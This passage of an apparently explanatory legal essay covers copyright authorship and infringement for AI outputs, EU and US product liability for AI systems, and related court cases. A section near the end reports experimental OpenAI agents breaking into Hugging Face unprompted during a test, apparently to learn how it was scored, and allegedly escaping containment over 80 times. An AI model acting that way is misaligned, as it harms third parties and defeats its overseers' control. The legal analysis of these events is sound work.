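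Makers of AI dramas have had more success in Chinese courts. A Guangzhou court gave two people suspended prison sentences for recording and reselling more than 1,700 works made with AI tools. Mondaq's *China court decision on AI copyright creation and copying* reports that the producers had supplied original scripts, plot outlines and detailed prompts. In 2026 a Wuhan court ruled against a company that had reposted a 47-episode drama under a new title with its own advertisements, according to 经视直播's *湖北首例AI短剧著作权侵权案宣判* (2026). Such cases reveal little about whether prompting counts as authorship, because whoever writes a script is its author, whatever software films it.

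### Free and creative choices in the European Union

Each EU country has its own copyright statute, but the Court of Justice of the European Union has given them a common definition of a work. A work must be its author's own intellectual creation, which means that it reflects the author's personality through free and creative choices.

*Painer* (2011) concerned newspapers that had printed, without permission, a school photographer's portraits of Natascha Kampusch, an Austrian girl who was later kidnapped. The Court held that a portrait photograph can be original, even though it may seem to leave little room for creativity, because the photographer can choose the background, pose and lighting beforehand, the framing and angle when taking the picture, and the developing technique or software afterwards. In *Cofemel* (2019), a dispute about jeans and T-shirts, the Court added that an attractive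 appearance is not enough for originality, that an object is not original if technical rules dictated its form, and that others must be able to identify the protected object precisely and objectively.

*Mio/Konektra*, decided in December 2025, joined two disputes about furniture. The Court held that even a free choice does not make an object original unless the choice leaves the mark of the author's personality on it. National judges may consider the author's intentions and the creative process, but these are neither necessary nor decisive. A designer therefore cannot get copyright in an ordinary table by describing the thought that went into it.

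None of these cases involved AI, and the Court's remarks about constraints do not fit AI well. A furniture maker may have no choice about the shape of a joint, whereas an image generator leaves plenty of choices open and then determines most of them itself. The remarks about the photographer fit better, since a prompt can mention every item on the *Painer* list, but mentioning an item does not fully determine it. A photographer who waits for evening captures the light they saw on the face in front of them, while a user who types "golden hour" gets one of many kinds of evening light on a face that the system supplied.

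Italy's highest civil court remarked in 2023, in a case about a digital picture of a flower, that using software does not rule out copyright, but that a judge would have to examine how far the software had replaced the artist's creative work. Later that year a Prague court rejected a claim to a picture made with the image generator DALL-E. The claimant said he had asked for two parties signing a contract in a formal setting in Prague, with only their hands visible, but offered no proof beyond his own word. The court added that the prompt was at most an idea for a picture. In February 2026 a local court in Munich refused to protect three AI-generated logos. It accepted that prompting could in principle make someone an author, but only if the user's creative decisions shaped the output itself, and it gave no credit for time and effort.

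Italy has since written the principle into its statute, which covers works made with AI tools if they result from the author's intellectual work. Despite the common EU definition, Ireland has a rule for computer-generated works modelled on the British one.

### Making the arrangements in the United Kingdom

A British court considered the authorship of computer output as early as 1985, in *Express Newspapers v. Liverpool Daily Post*. A newspaper had used a computer to produce grids of letters for a prize competition, and a rival that copied them argued that they had no human author. The judge rejected this argument, comparing it to calling a pen the author of whatever someone writes with it.

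In the United Kingdom, section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers computer-generated literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works that have no human author. The law treats whoever undertook "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author. Copyright lasts 50 years from the end of the year in which the work was made, rather than the usual 70 years after the author's death. The deemed author gets no moral rights, such as the right to be named as the author.

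Under section 9(3) of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work is the person who makes the arrangements necessary for its creation, and that person need not control its expression. The Act defines a film's producer in nearly the same words, and a producer may raise the money and hire the crew without deciding anything about what appears on the screen. Likewise, a person could set up a system, leave it running overnight and own the copyright in pictures that nobody had imagined. The unpredictability of the output does not matter, because the subsection applies only where there is no human expression to control.

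It is less clear who makes the arrangements for an AI image. The user chooses the subject and starts the process, but the developer trained the model, and a company may run it on its own servers. The nearest case is *Nova v. Mazooma* (2006), about a video game of pool. Each shot produced new images on the screen, and the judge held that the player was not their author because he had only played the game. The author was the person who had designed the game's elements and rules and written the program. An AI company could cite this case against its users. However, a user who asks for a particular scene contributes more than a player who takes a shot, and the company never planned the scene.

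The subsection is also hard to reconcile with the originality requirement in British law. In *THJ v. Sheridan* (2023) the Court of Appeal confirmed that an original work must be its author's own intellectual creation, a standard Britain took from EU law. A work without a human author is nobody's intellectual creation, so perhaps no computer-generated picture can satisfy both the subsection and this standard. One answer is that Parliament must have meant section 9(3) to have some effect, so judges should assess originality differently for these works. No court has settled the question.

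In a December 2024 consultation, the government favoured removing the provision unless someone produced evidence that it encouraged creativity. In March 2026 the government proposed to abolish the protection for works with no human author and keep it for works that people make with AI's help, but only Parliament can repeal the provision.

### One image under four rules

Suppose a freelance illustrator makes a picture of a lighthouse in a storm. She runs an open model on her own computer and writes a forty-term prompt describing the subject, light, colours and viewpoint. Over twenty runs, she changes one term or setting at a time and saves every version with its seed. She does not draw or retouch any of the picture.

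In the United States, the Copyright Office would probably refuse to register the picture because the user contributed only prompts and settings. Nobody would own the copyright, and the saved versions would mainly show that an image generator similar to Midjourney had made the picture.

In China she would probably own the copyright in the picture. Her records are much better than Zhou's, she can reproduce the picture, and her changes are similar to Li's, but she made more of them. A court that followed the Zhangjiagang ruling might still ask whether her changes were distinctive or just typical of pictures of stormy lighthouses.

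In most of the EU the result would depend on what the forty terms determined in the picture. "Dramatic" and "cinematic" would not help her in Munich. If she had asked for a red lighthouse at the far left, seen from the waterline, with a single lit window, and the picture showed all of this, she could argue that it reflected her own choices. Her records would help her prove that she had made those choices, but under *Mio/Konektra* they could not make an ordinary picture protectable. A judge could reasonably decide either way, and any protection should cover only the features she chose.

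In the United Kingdom she has two routes to copyright. If her choices were enough for authorship, she owns the copyright for her life plus 70 years. If they were not, section 9(3) applies, and she is the obvious person to have made the arrangements, because she installed the model, ran it and chose the settings. She would then have copyright for 50 years, unless a court rejected the picture as unoriginal. Repealing section 9(3) would remove this second route.

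These answers can all be correct because the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, leaves the extent of protection to the law of the country where the owner claims it. A poster company in Shanghai would probably need her permission to print the lighthouse image, but one in Chicago would not.

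## Who answers for an infringing output

Suppose the lighthouse picture is a near-copy of a photograph in the model's training data. The photographer's claim does not depend on whether the illustrator was creative. Anyone who copies, adapts or publishes a protected work without permission infringes its copyright, unless an exception such as fair use applies. The photographer's lawyer has to work out who did the copying or who must answer for it.

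US law separates direct infringers, who do the copying or publishing themselves, from secondary infringers, who are liable for someone else's infringement. Direct infringement requires no knowledge or intent. In 1976 a New York judge found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied the tune of "He's So Fine" in "My Sweet Lord", and held him liable. State of mind mainly affects damages. A court can award up to $150,000 per work against a wilful infringer, and as little as $200 against someone who had no reason to suspect they were infringing.

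### Volitional conduct

A rule this strict would be hard on anyone who owns a machine that copies automatically. In *Netcom* (1995), the owners of Scientology texts sued an internet access provider because its computers had stored and passed on a critic's posts, as they did with every post. The court held that a direct infringer's conduct must include "some element of volition or causation", and according to an article in the National Law Review, cases about automated systems have depended on this requirement ever since. "Volition" here means that the defendant did the copying, whether or not it wanted to infringe. Owning the equipment is not enough.

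In *Cablevision* (2008), a cable company let subscribers record programmes on hard drives in its building. A federal appeals court held that the subscriber who ordered a recording made the copy. The court reasoned that a system that automatically carries out a command does not act volitionally, unlike an employee who photocopies a book at a customer's request. It added that the company had less control over these recordings than over its video-on-demand service, for which it picked the programmes.

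Spencer West's *Is Perplexity’s ‘no volition’ copyright strategy a clever legal shield* explains that Perplexity, whose "answer engine" writes replies using material from the web, has built its defence on this decision. Perplexity used the argument against Encyclopaedia Britannica in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company told the court that outputs copying the New York Times or the Chicago Tribune came from users' queries, and blamed "highly atypical, litigation-driven" behaviour. In August it made a similar argument against CNN.

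The comparison with *Cablevision* is weaker than it looks because Perplexity's system selects the sources and how much of each to repeat, whereas Cablevision's recorder returned the complete, unchanged episode that the subscriber had chosen. If someone asks what happened in the Senate yesterday and the reply contains three paragraphs from a newspaper, the user did not choose those paragraphs. In his dissent in *Aereo* (2014), a case about streaming television, Justice Antonin Scalia proposed a similar test based on whether the company or its customers selected the copyrighted content.

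Perplexity's argument is stronger when the user asks for the full text of a named article. It may still fail, because a video-on-demand customer also names the film, and the cable company is still responsible for stocking the library. Whether training a model counts as stocking a library depends on whether the model keeps the work in a form people can retrieve. IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024) reported that in August 2024, in a suit by artists against the company behind Stable Diffusion, a California judge said whether the claim was one of direct infringement or inducement depended on how the model works.

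Who runs the system also matters. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2025), in *Talkin’ ’Bout AI Generation*, warn that "generative AI" is not one product from one company. The illustrator ran an open model on her own computer, so its developer took no action when she generated the lighthouse. To sue the developer as a direct infringer, the photographer would have to rely on copying during training, or argue that the model contains a copy of the photograph.

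### Vicarious infringement

A company that did not make the copy may be liable for failing to stop the copying. Vicarious liability in copyright grew out of the rule that employers answer for their employees, but it no longer requires employment. The defendant must have the right and ability to supervise the infringing activity and a direct financial interest in it. In *Shapiro, Bernstein v. H.L. Green* (1963), a chain of stores was liable for bootleg records that an independent concession sold on its premises, because the chain could supervise the concession and took a share of its sales.

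For infringing outputs, having the power to control is enough, and a defendant who has it but does nothing is worse off than one who never had it. Napster, the music-sharing service, stored no songs, but it could search its index for infringing files and bar the users who shared them. In 2001 an appeals court held that it was probably liable for not doing so. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, says most courts accept that a company can supervise its users if it can cut off their access.

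A company that runs a chatbot has more power than Napster had. It can close accounts, block prompts, check each answer before the user sees it, and retrain the model. OpenAI installed a filter to block regurgitated text from protected books and articles, and in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered it to hand over 88 million output logs from before the filter existed, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). A working filter is good evidence that the company could have blocked some of those outputs earlier.

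The financial interest is harder to prove. When record companies sued the internet provider Cox Communications over its subscribers' file-sharing, an appeals court rejected their vicarious liability claim because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online, and there was no evidence that the chance to infringe had attracted them. Most chatbot subscribers also pay a flat fee, and probably few signed up to read old newspaper articles. A company that runs an image generator may face a stronger claim if the claimant can show that people subscribe to make pictures of film characters.

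Secondary liability also requires a direct infringer. Eight music publishers sued Anthropic because its chatbot, Claude, could produce their song lyrics. In 2025 a California court at first dismissed the secondary claims because the publishers had shown only that unidentified users might ask for lyrics, not that anyone had infringed (Loeb & Loeb, *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*, 2025). A publisher that prompts a chatbot for its own lyrics does not infringe its own copyright, so it needs evidence of what other people typed. The court let an amended complaint proceed that October.

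### Contributory infringement after Cox

For more than 50 years, courts also held people liable if they knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. This was the obvious claim to bring against AI companies, which know that some users will extract protected works. The Supreme Court eliminated most of this basis for liability in March 2026, in the same file-sharing lawsuit.

Record companies sent the internet provider Cox 163,148 notices of infringement in about two years. Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts, but it terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement, while terminating hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the companies a billion dollars. In the US Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people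 to use its service for infringement, and that knowing about infringement and failing to stop it is not enough. A claimant can prove intent by showing either that the provider induced the infringement by actively encouraging it, or that the service is tailored to infringement, meaning that it has no substantial lawful use.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but thought the rule too narrow. She wrote that it would let a provider safely sell a connection to a customer who says the other provider in town cut him off for piracy. Ochoa objects that the majority borrowed its reasoning from a case about video recorders, whose maker had no dealings with customers after the sale, while a service provider has a continuing relationship with its customers and can act on what it learns.

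Claimants against AI companies quickly gave up secondary claims. The music publishers dropped theirs against Anthropic, and by June the New York Times had abandoned its contributory claim against OpenAI, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026). The newspaper tried to add a claim against Microsoft for building the computing platform on which OpenAI trained its models, but in August the judge refused to let it amend its complaint.

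A general-purpose chatbot is not tailored to infringement, because most of its uses are lawful, but parts of a product may be. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes a case against the chipmaker NVIDIA in which authors challenged scripts that allegedly did nothing but download and prepare a dataset containing pirated books. In May 2026 the court considered the scripts separately from the lawful toolkit around them and let the claim proceed. By that reasoning, an add-on trained to draw a single cartoon character is riskier for its maker than the image model it plugs into.

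Inducement is the issue in the leading case about image generators. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, citing its outputs for prompts such as "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie" (Radel-Cormann (2025), in *[US] Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney*, summarises the complaint). In July 2026 Midjourney asked the court to reject the contributory claim. Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026) reports its argument that there is no evidence it displayed protected material or encouraged users to produce it. The studios reply that *Cox* leaves room for claims that a company intentionally promoted infringement. Their direct claim does not depend on this argument. At the end of September the parties were still exchanging evidence, including Midjourney's training data.

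Marketing will matter a good deal in such cases. Before *Cox*, as Naraghi's *Courts Decline to Short Circuit AI Copyright Claims* describes, a court allowed publishers to sue the AI company Cohere for inducement because it had allegedly designed and marketed its system to deliver news content, including whole articles. That theory should survive. It is less clear whether a company that simply ignores complaints is liable. Six days after *Cox*, a California court let a photographer proceed against Twitter, which had allegedly done nothing about more than 100 notices, and distinguished Cox as a company that had at least tried. That ruling is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's statement that a failure to act is not enough.

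*Cox* also makes the volitional conduct defence much more useful. A company that persuaded a court that its user made the copy used to face a contributory claim next. Now it may face only a vicarious claim, which a flat monthly fee may defeat. A provider could have great power over an output, know that it infringes, and still not be liable. Chinese courts, by contrast, have held AI platforms liable for contributing to infringement in cases about Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* says the courts look at whether a platform profited and failed to install reasonable controls such as filters.

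### GEMA v. OpenAI

A German court has come closest to directly deciding whether the user or the developer answers for an infringing output. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. The prompts simply gave a song's title and asked for its words, chorus or guitar chords.

On 11 November 2025 the Munich regional court, LG München I (2025), ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics in two ways. Its models contained the lyrics in reproducible form, which made the models themselves unlawful copies, and their answers copied the lyrics again. The EU exception for text and data mining did not apply, because it covers copies made to prepare works for analysis, while a memorised song is available for anyone to read.

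OpenAI argued that the users who typed the prompts were responsible for the answers. The judges held that OpenAI had *Tatherrschaft*, control over the act, a concept best known from German criminal law. The company had selected the training data, trained the models and determined what they memorised, so users who typed simple prompts only triggered the copying. Users can take over that control if they provoke an output, but asking for song lyrics does not count as provocation.

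Under *Cablevision*, by contrast, the user might well have been the copier, because they named the song. I think the Munich court's reasoning is better for memorised text, because a song title contains none of the lyrics, so they have to come from the model the developer trained.

OpenAI called such regurgitation a "rare bug" that it was working to fix. The judges did not accept unpredictability as an excuse. They said that the risk of memorisation comes entirely from the operator's side, and that the exception does not cover the training even if nobody can yet prevent memorisation.

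The court ordered OpenAI to stop and held it liable for damages, with the amount to be set later. It rejected only GEMA's claim that attributing garbled lyrics to the songwriters had violated their personality rights. The judgment is not final, and HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists an appeal as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Both sides had suggested referring the questions of EU law to the Court of Justice, but the judges declined, even though a Hungarian case raising some of them was already pending there. The appeal court may also have to decide what counts as provocation. A user who pastes in a first verse and asks for the rest, or who tricks a filter, is much more likely to have provoked the output than one who asks for a chorus. Perplexity's complaint about "atypical" users would be stronger in those cases.

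### Too little control to own it, enough to infringe

A user who directs a system too little to be the author of an image may still direct it enough to infringe someone else's copyright. In the United States, users are the authors only of the expression they determined. But a user can directly infringe by causing someone else's expression to be copied, even unintentionally and without deciding any of the details. Someone who types "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie" and gets a convincing still would not be its author but could be a direct infringer.

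A person who photocopies a novel contributes no expression and so owns nothing new, but still infringes because the copy is faithful. Control over the expression does not prevent infringement either. A painter who makes an unauthorised portrait of Chewbacca infringes despite controlling every brushstroke.

The two findings are hard to reconcile, though. The Copyright Office denies authorship to prompters because the system does more than carry out their instructions, while *Cablevision* treats the customer as the copier because the system only carries out instructions. Both can be true of the Chewbacca prompt because they concern different features of the picture. The user chose the character, which infringes, and the system determined the pose and lighting, which nobody owns.

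Suppose a user asks for a cheerful plumber in a video game and gets Nintendo's Mario. The system turned the user's idea into that character. If a court held that the user made the picture because the user chose the character, it would contradict the finding that the user is not the author. It could avoid the contradiction by requiring only that the user's click caused the picture, but the developer's choices also caused it and had far more to do with how the character looks. The Munich court's answer fits this case best.

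Users can also infringe by uploading a protected work, before any output exists. Clifford Chance's *AI and copyright* (2026) noted in July that courts had yet to address this, but a Los Angeles case comes close to doing so. Alcon Entertainment, which owns the rights to *Blade Runner 2049*, refused to let Elon Musk use a still from the film at a Tesla event. It alleges that he or Tesla then put the still into an image generator and showed the result for 11 seconds. According to Reason's *Judge Lets Blade Runner 2049 Copyright Suit Against Elon Musk and Tesla*, the judge let the claim about copying the still go forward without deciding whether the output resembled it too closely.

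Liability for publishing is simpler. If the illustrator sells her lighthouse picture as a poster, she distributes a copy of the photograph and infringes directly, whether she, the model or its developer made the picture.

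## The manufacturer's control over an AI product

In the lighthouse case, the photographer's lawyer had to work out who had done the copying. A lawyer whose client was injured by an AI product often doesn't need to work out who did the harmful act, because product liability is strict. For example, the maker of an exploding bottle has to pay even though it did not decide that this bottle would explode.

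In product liability, the relevant control is over the product rather than any single output. For most goods, the manufacturer's control ended at the sale. A kettle maker cannot repair a kettle in a customer's kitchen, so the law did not hold it liable for defects that arose after the sale. An AI developer can retrain a chatbot, add a filter or switch it off long after people have started using it, and new European Union rules make the developer liable for defects that arise while it has that control.

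### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It covers products that first reach the market after 8 December 2026 (a correction in May changed the date from 9 December), and the old rules still govern earlier products. Software now counts as a product however the customer gets it, including through the cloud. The preamble, in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), lists AI systems as an example of software and treats their developers as manufacturers. A company that sells another firm's system under its own brand is also a manufacturer.

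The Directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop and supply outside any commercial activity. If a company builds a hobbyist's free model into a product it sells, the company, not the hobbyist, is liable for the model's defects.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public may reasonably expect. Judges must consider, among other things, the product's foreseeable uses and any ability it has to keep learning after release. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm this causes.

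Information is not a product under EU product liability law, which makes it unclear whether a manufacturer is liable for a chatbot's advice. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours. The writer had meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A developer whose chatbot gave the same advice would cite that case. The injured user would have a good reply, because the chatbot's software composes its advice, whereas a columnist wrote the newspaper's text, and the preamble to the new rules covers damage that software causes "through its execution".

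Only people, not companies, can claim under the Directive. They can recover for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. They cannot recover financial losses that do not result from such harm, for example the cost of an expensive hotel booked by an AI agent. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand would therefore be strictly liable for an injury but not for a bad transaction, and that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses from its agent.

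### Control after the sale

A manufacturer has control if it adds a component, supplies an update or modifies the product, or agrees to someone else doing so. It also has control if it can supply updates, itself or through another company, even if it never does.

A manufacturer does not consent to a third party's add-on merely by making the connection technically possible or by recommending a brand. For example, a developer does not control every calendar program just because its agent can connect to any of them.

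A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. But it cannot use this defence if the defect comes from something within its control, namely software (including updates), the lack of an update needed for safety, a substantial modification, or a related service such as the live traffic data in a satnav.

A phone app might use an AI model to advise people with diabetes on insulin doses. It works well when it goes on sale, but the developer later switches to a cheaper model that misjudges some meals, and a user injects too much and collapses. Although the defect did not exist when the app went on sale, the defence fails because an update introduced it. The defence also fails if the developer changes nothing and the app becomes dangerous because attackers find a security hole that the developer could have fixed. The Directive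 does not oblige anyone to issue updates, but a manufacturer that could have issued one is liable for the harm that follows from not doing so. A user who ignores a fix that would have prevented the harm may lose some or all of the compensation.

Tying liability to the power to update gives companies a reason to give up that power. A developer that runs a model on its own servers keeps control of it, but one that sells a downloadable model cannot change the copies on customers' computers and might argue that its control ended with the download. It would still have trouble with the timing defence, because a downloaded model's weights do not change by themselves, so a dangerous answer it gives in its third year was usually already possible on the day of release.

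### When someone else retrains the model

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market, counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. For example, a hospital supplier might buy a general language model, train it further on old case notes and sell it to emergency departments to decide which patients see a doctor first. The supplier's modification is substantial if product safety rules class it as such. Where those rules set no threshold, the modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and it must also create a new hazard, change the existing one or increase the risk.

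The supplier can avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part it did not affect. Someone who replaces a tractor's engine can show that they did not touch the brakes, but extra training can shift weights throughout a network, so there may be no untouched part. The best available evidence would probably be a comparison of the original and retrained models. If the original ranks a heart attack as minor in 30 of 1,000 trials and the retrained model does so in 31, the extra training is a poor explanation for the error. If the original does so in only 2, the extra training is a likely cause, and the supplier would have difficulty using this defence.

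The original developer may also remain liable. Agreeing to a modification brings it within the developer's control, so a company that sells retraining as a service and does it on its own servers will find it hard to argue that the customer's version is someone else's product. A system that keeps learning after release can also substantially modify itself. Under the preamble, the product counts as newly on the market when that change happens, which restarts the ten-year period within which victims can usually sue.

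### Proving a defect in a system nobody can read

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is a heavy burden when even the developer cannot say why the system did what it did. The Directive lightens this burden. A claimant who presents a plausible case can obtain relevant evidence from the company, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The judge must presume a defect if the company withholds that evidence, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm, lacks logs that the law required it to keep, or obviously malfunctions in ordinary use.

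Another presumption, the most useful one for AI, applies when proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, for example because of technical complexity. The claimant then need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works. Suppose a judge is about 60 per cent sure that the insulin app's error caused the user's collapse. In a country whose courts normally demand something close to certainty, the user would lose. With the presumption, the user wins unless the developer can rebut it, so the difficulty of explaining the system falls mainly on the developer.

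### National laws and a withdrawn directive

EU countries have to write the Directive into their own law by 9 December 2026. As of August, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, twelve more countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Germany's parliament passed its act in October (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). A Swedish parliamentary committee backed a bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027, three weeks after the deadline (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). As of 4 December, the Austrian government had not put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

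Delay matters because a directive binds governments, and an individual generally cannot rely on it directly against a private company. An Austrian injured by an AI product the day after the deadline will have to sue under the existing Austrian statute or seek compensation from the state for being late. Judges should read the statute in line with the Directive as far as the statute's wording allows.

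The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for people who have to prove fault. If a bank or employer broke a duty of care in using an AI system, the directive would in some circumstances have let a court presume that the breach caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The new product liability presumptions help people who sue over a defective product, but not those who claim that someone used a sound product badly.

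### Design defects in the United States

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. A manufacturing defect affects a single item that differs from its design, like a kettle with a loose wire. Copies of an AI model are identical, so claims usually concern the design they share. Many courts find a design defective if it carried foreseeable risks that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. Others ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. California uses versions of both tests.

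Misuse by the customer does not automatically excuse the manufacturer. In *LeBouef v. Goodyear* (1980), a man who had been drinking drove a Mercury Cougar at more than 100 miles an hour, and the tread came off a tyre that was not safe at that speed. Although the driver had full control of the car, a federal appeals court held Ford liable for failing to warn. Ford had marketed the car's performance to young drivers and could expect some of them to drive that fast.

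*Garcia v. Character Technologies* applied product liability law to a chatbot app. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a service whose bots play fictional characters. She sued the company, its founders and Google. Among other defects, Garcia alleged that the app did not check users' ages and gave them no way to exclude indecent content. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas or expression within it. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment, and she allowed a claim against Google as a component supplier.

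Garcia could base her claim on decisions that people at the company had certainly made, such as opening the service to children, without showing that anyone had chosen the chatbot's words. But Judge Conway was only deciding whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, without disclosing terms, so no jury or appeals court ruled on whether the design was defective.

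### Dividing the blame in Benavides v. Tesla

*Benavides v. Tesla* reached a jury. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee admitted that he had not been watching the road. He was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of speed. Tesla argued that the crash was entirely his fault, while the plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had done too little to make sure they paid attention.

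In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee, who had settled separately, 67 per cent. The jury put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

Drivers often take the blame when automated cars crash, and McGee took most of it here. But the jury counted both his control of the car that evening and Tesla's earlier control over where Autopilot would switch on. Under the EU Directive, the percentages would have mattered less to the victims, because a manufacturer's liability does not shrink when a third party also contributed to the harm. The victims could have claimed the full loss from Tesla and left Tesla to pursue McGee under national law. However, the Directive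 covers only losses, so they could not have claimed punitive damages under it.

### Why unpredictability is no excuse

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm. A developer therefore cannot defend itself by saying that nobody chose the harmful output because the system acted on its own. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that somebody else was partly at fault.

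Unpredictability still affects liability through foreseeability, but only in part, because courts generally ask whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact event. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines in one conversation in a million and holds 500 million conversations a week. The developer cannot predict which conversations will go wrong, but it can expect about 500 a week.

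Unpredictable outputs weaken an author's copyright claim but do not help a manufacturer defend against liability. Someone who prompts an image generator claims to have decided particular features of the picture, and unpredictability is evidence against that. An injured person claims only that the developer released a product that could produce the harmful output, not that the developer decided that particular output. The wider the range of outputs a developer leaves open, the stronger the injured person's claim becomes.

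The Directive leaves a narrower defence. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, either at release or while the product was within its control. The standard is the best knowledge available anywhere, not what the company knew. A developer can hardly use this defence for invented facts, because everyone in the industry knows that language models produce them. The defence might succeed for a type of failure that no researcher had yet observed, but probably not for long after someone published the discovery if the developer could still update the product. Countries can restrict the defence. Reed Smith reports that Germany keeps it, except for genetically engineered products, while Finland continues to exclude it.

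### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. The independent evaluator METR found in its August 2026 *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents joined in and seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

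California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), which relays reports by the Guardian and the BBC, says the state is suing for public nuisance and unfair competition and wants civil penalties and changes to the company's practices. Katz's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (2026) reports the allegation that experimental agents escaped containment more than 80 times. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigations.

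OpenAI built the agents, ran them and designed the test, so no customer or outside deployer stood between it and the harm. It had every kind of control except over what the agents did, but product liability fits this case worse than it fits *Garcia*. OpenAI had not sold the agents. The EU Directive does treat a company that builds a product for its own use as a manufacturer, but it applies only once someone places the product on the EU market or first uses it commercially in the EU. Even then, Hugging Face could not claim because it is a company, and a person could not claim for the loss of data they used for work.

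A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, and it does not require a sale. States differ on how much the defendant's control matters. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a nuisance judgment against an opioid manufacturer partly because the company no longer controlled the drugs once it had sold them. California courts have asked whether the defendant created or helped to create the nuisance. OpenAI looks exposed under either approach, since the agents were still on its own systems. The state may find it harder to show that a break-in at one company interfered with a public right. That may be why Bonta talked about what such agents could do to the power grid.

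AB 316 should stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents caused the harm by themselves, although the statute concerns harm "to the plaintiff", and OpenAI may say that the state did not suffer it. The main dispute would then be about foreseeability and precautions. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports OpenAI's public reply that the suit "appears to single out" the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. If every lab has identified it, OpenAI may not have been unusually careless, but it will struggle to argue that nobody foresaw the problem. Following industry practice would not be enough to show that its precautions were adequate. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking radios that would have warned them of a storm, although few tugs carried them.

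### Objections from industry

In an entry in the parliamentary Lobbyregister (2026), the German industry federation BDI objects that the new rules shift a balanced system against industry, make the law less certain and invite abusive claims. It wants courts to interpret the rules narrowly and protect trade secrets better. In DIHK's *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the chambers of commerce similarly call for procedural fairness in disclosure. Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat, raised the issue of the burden on manufacturers, especially component makers, in its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

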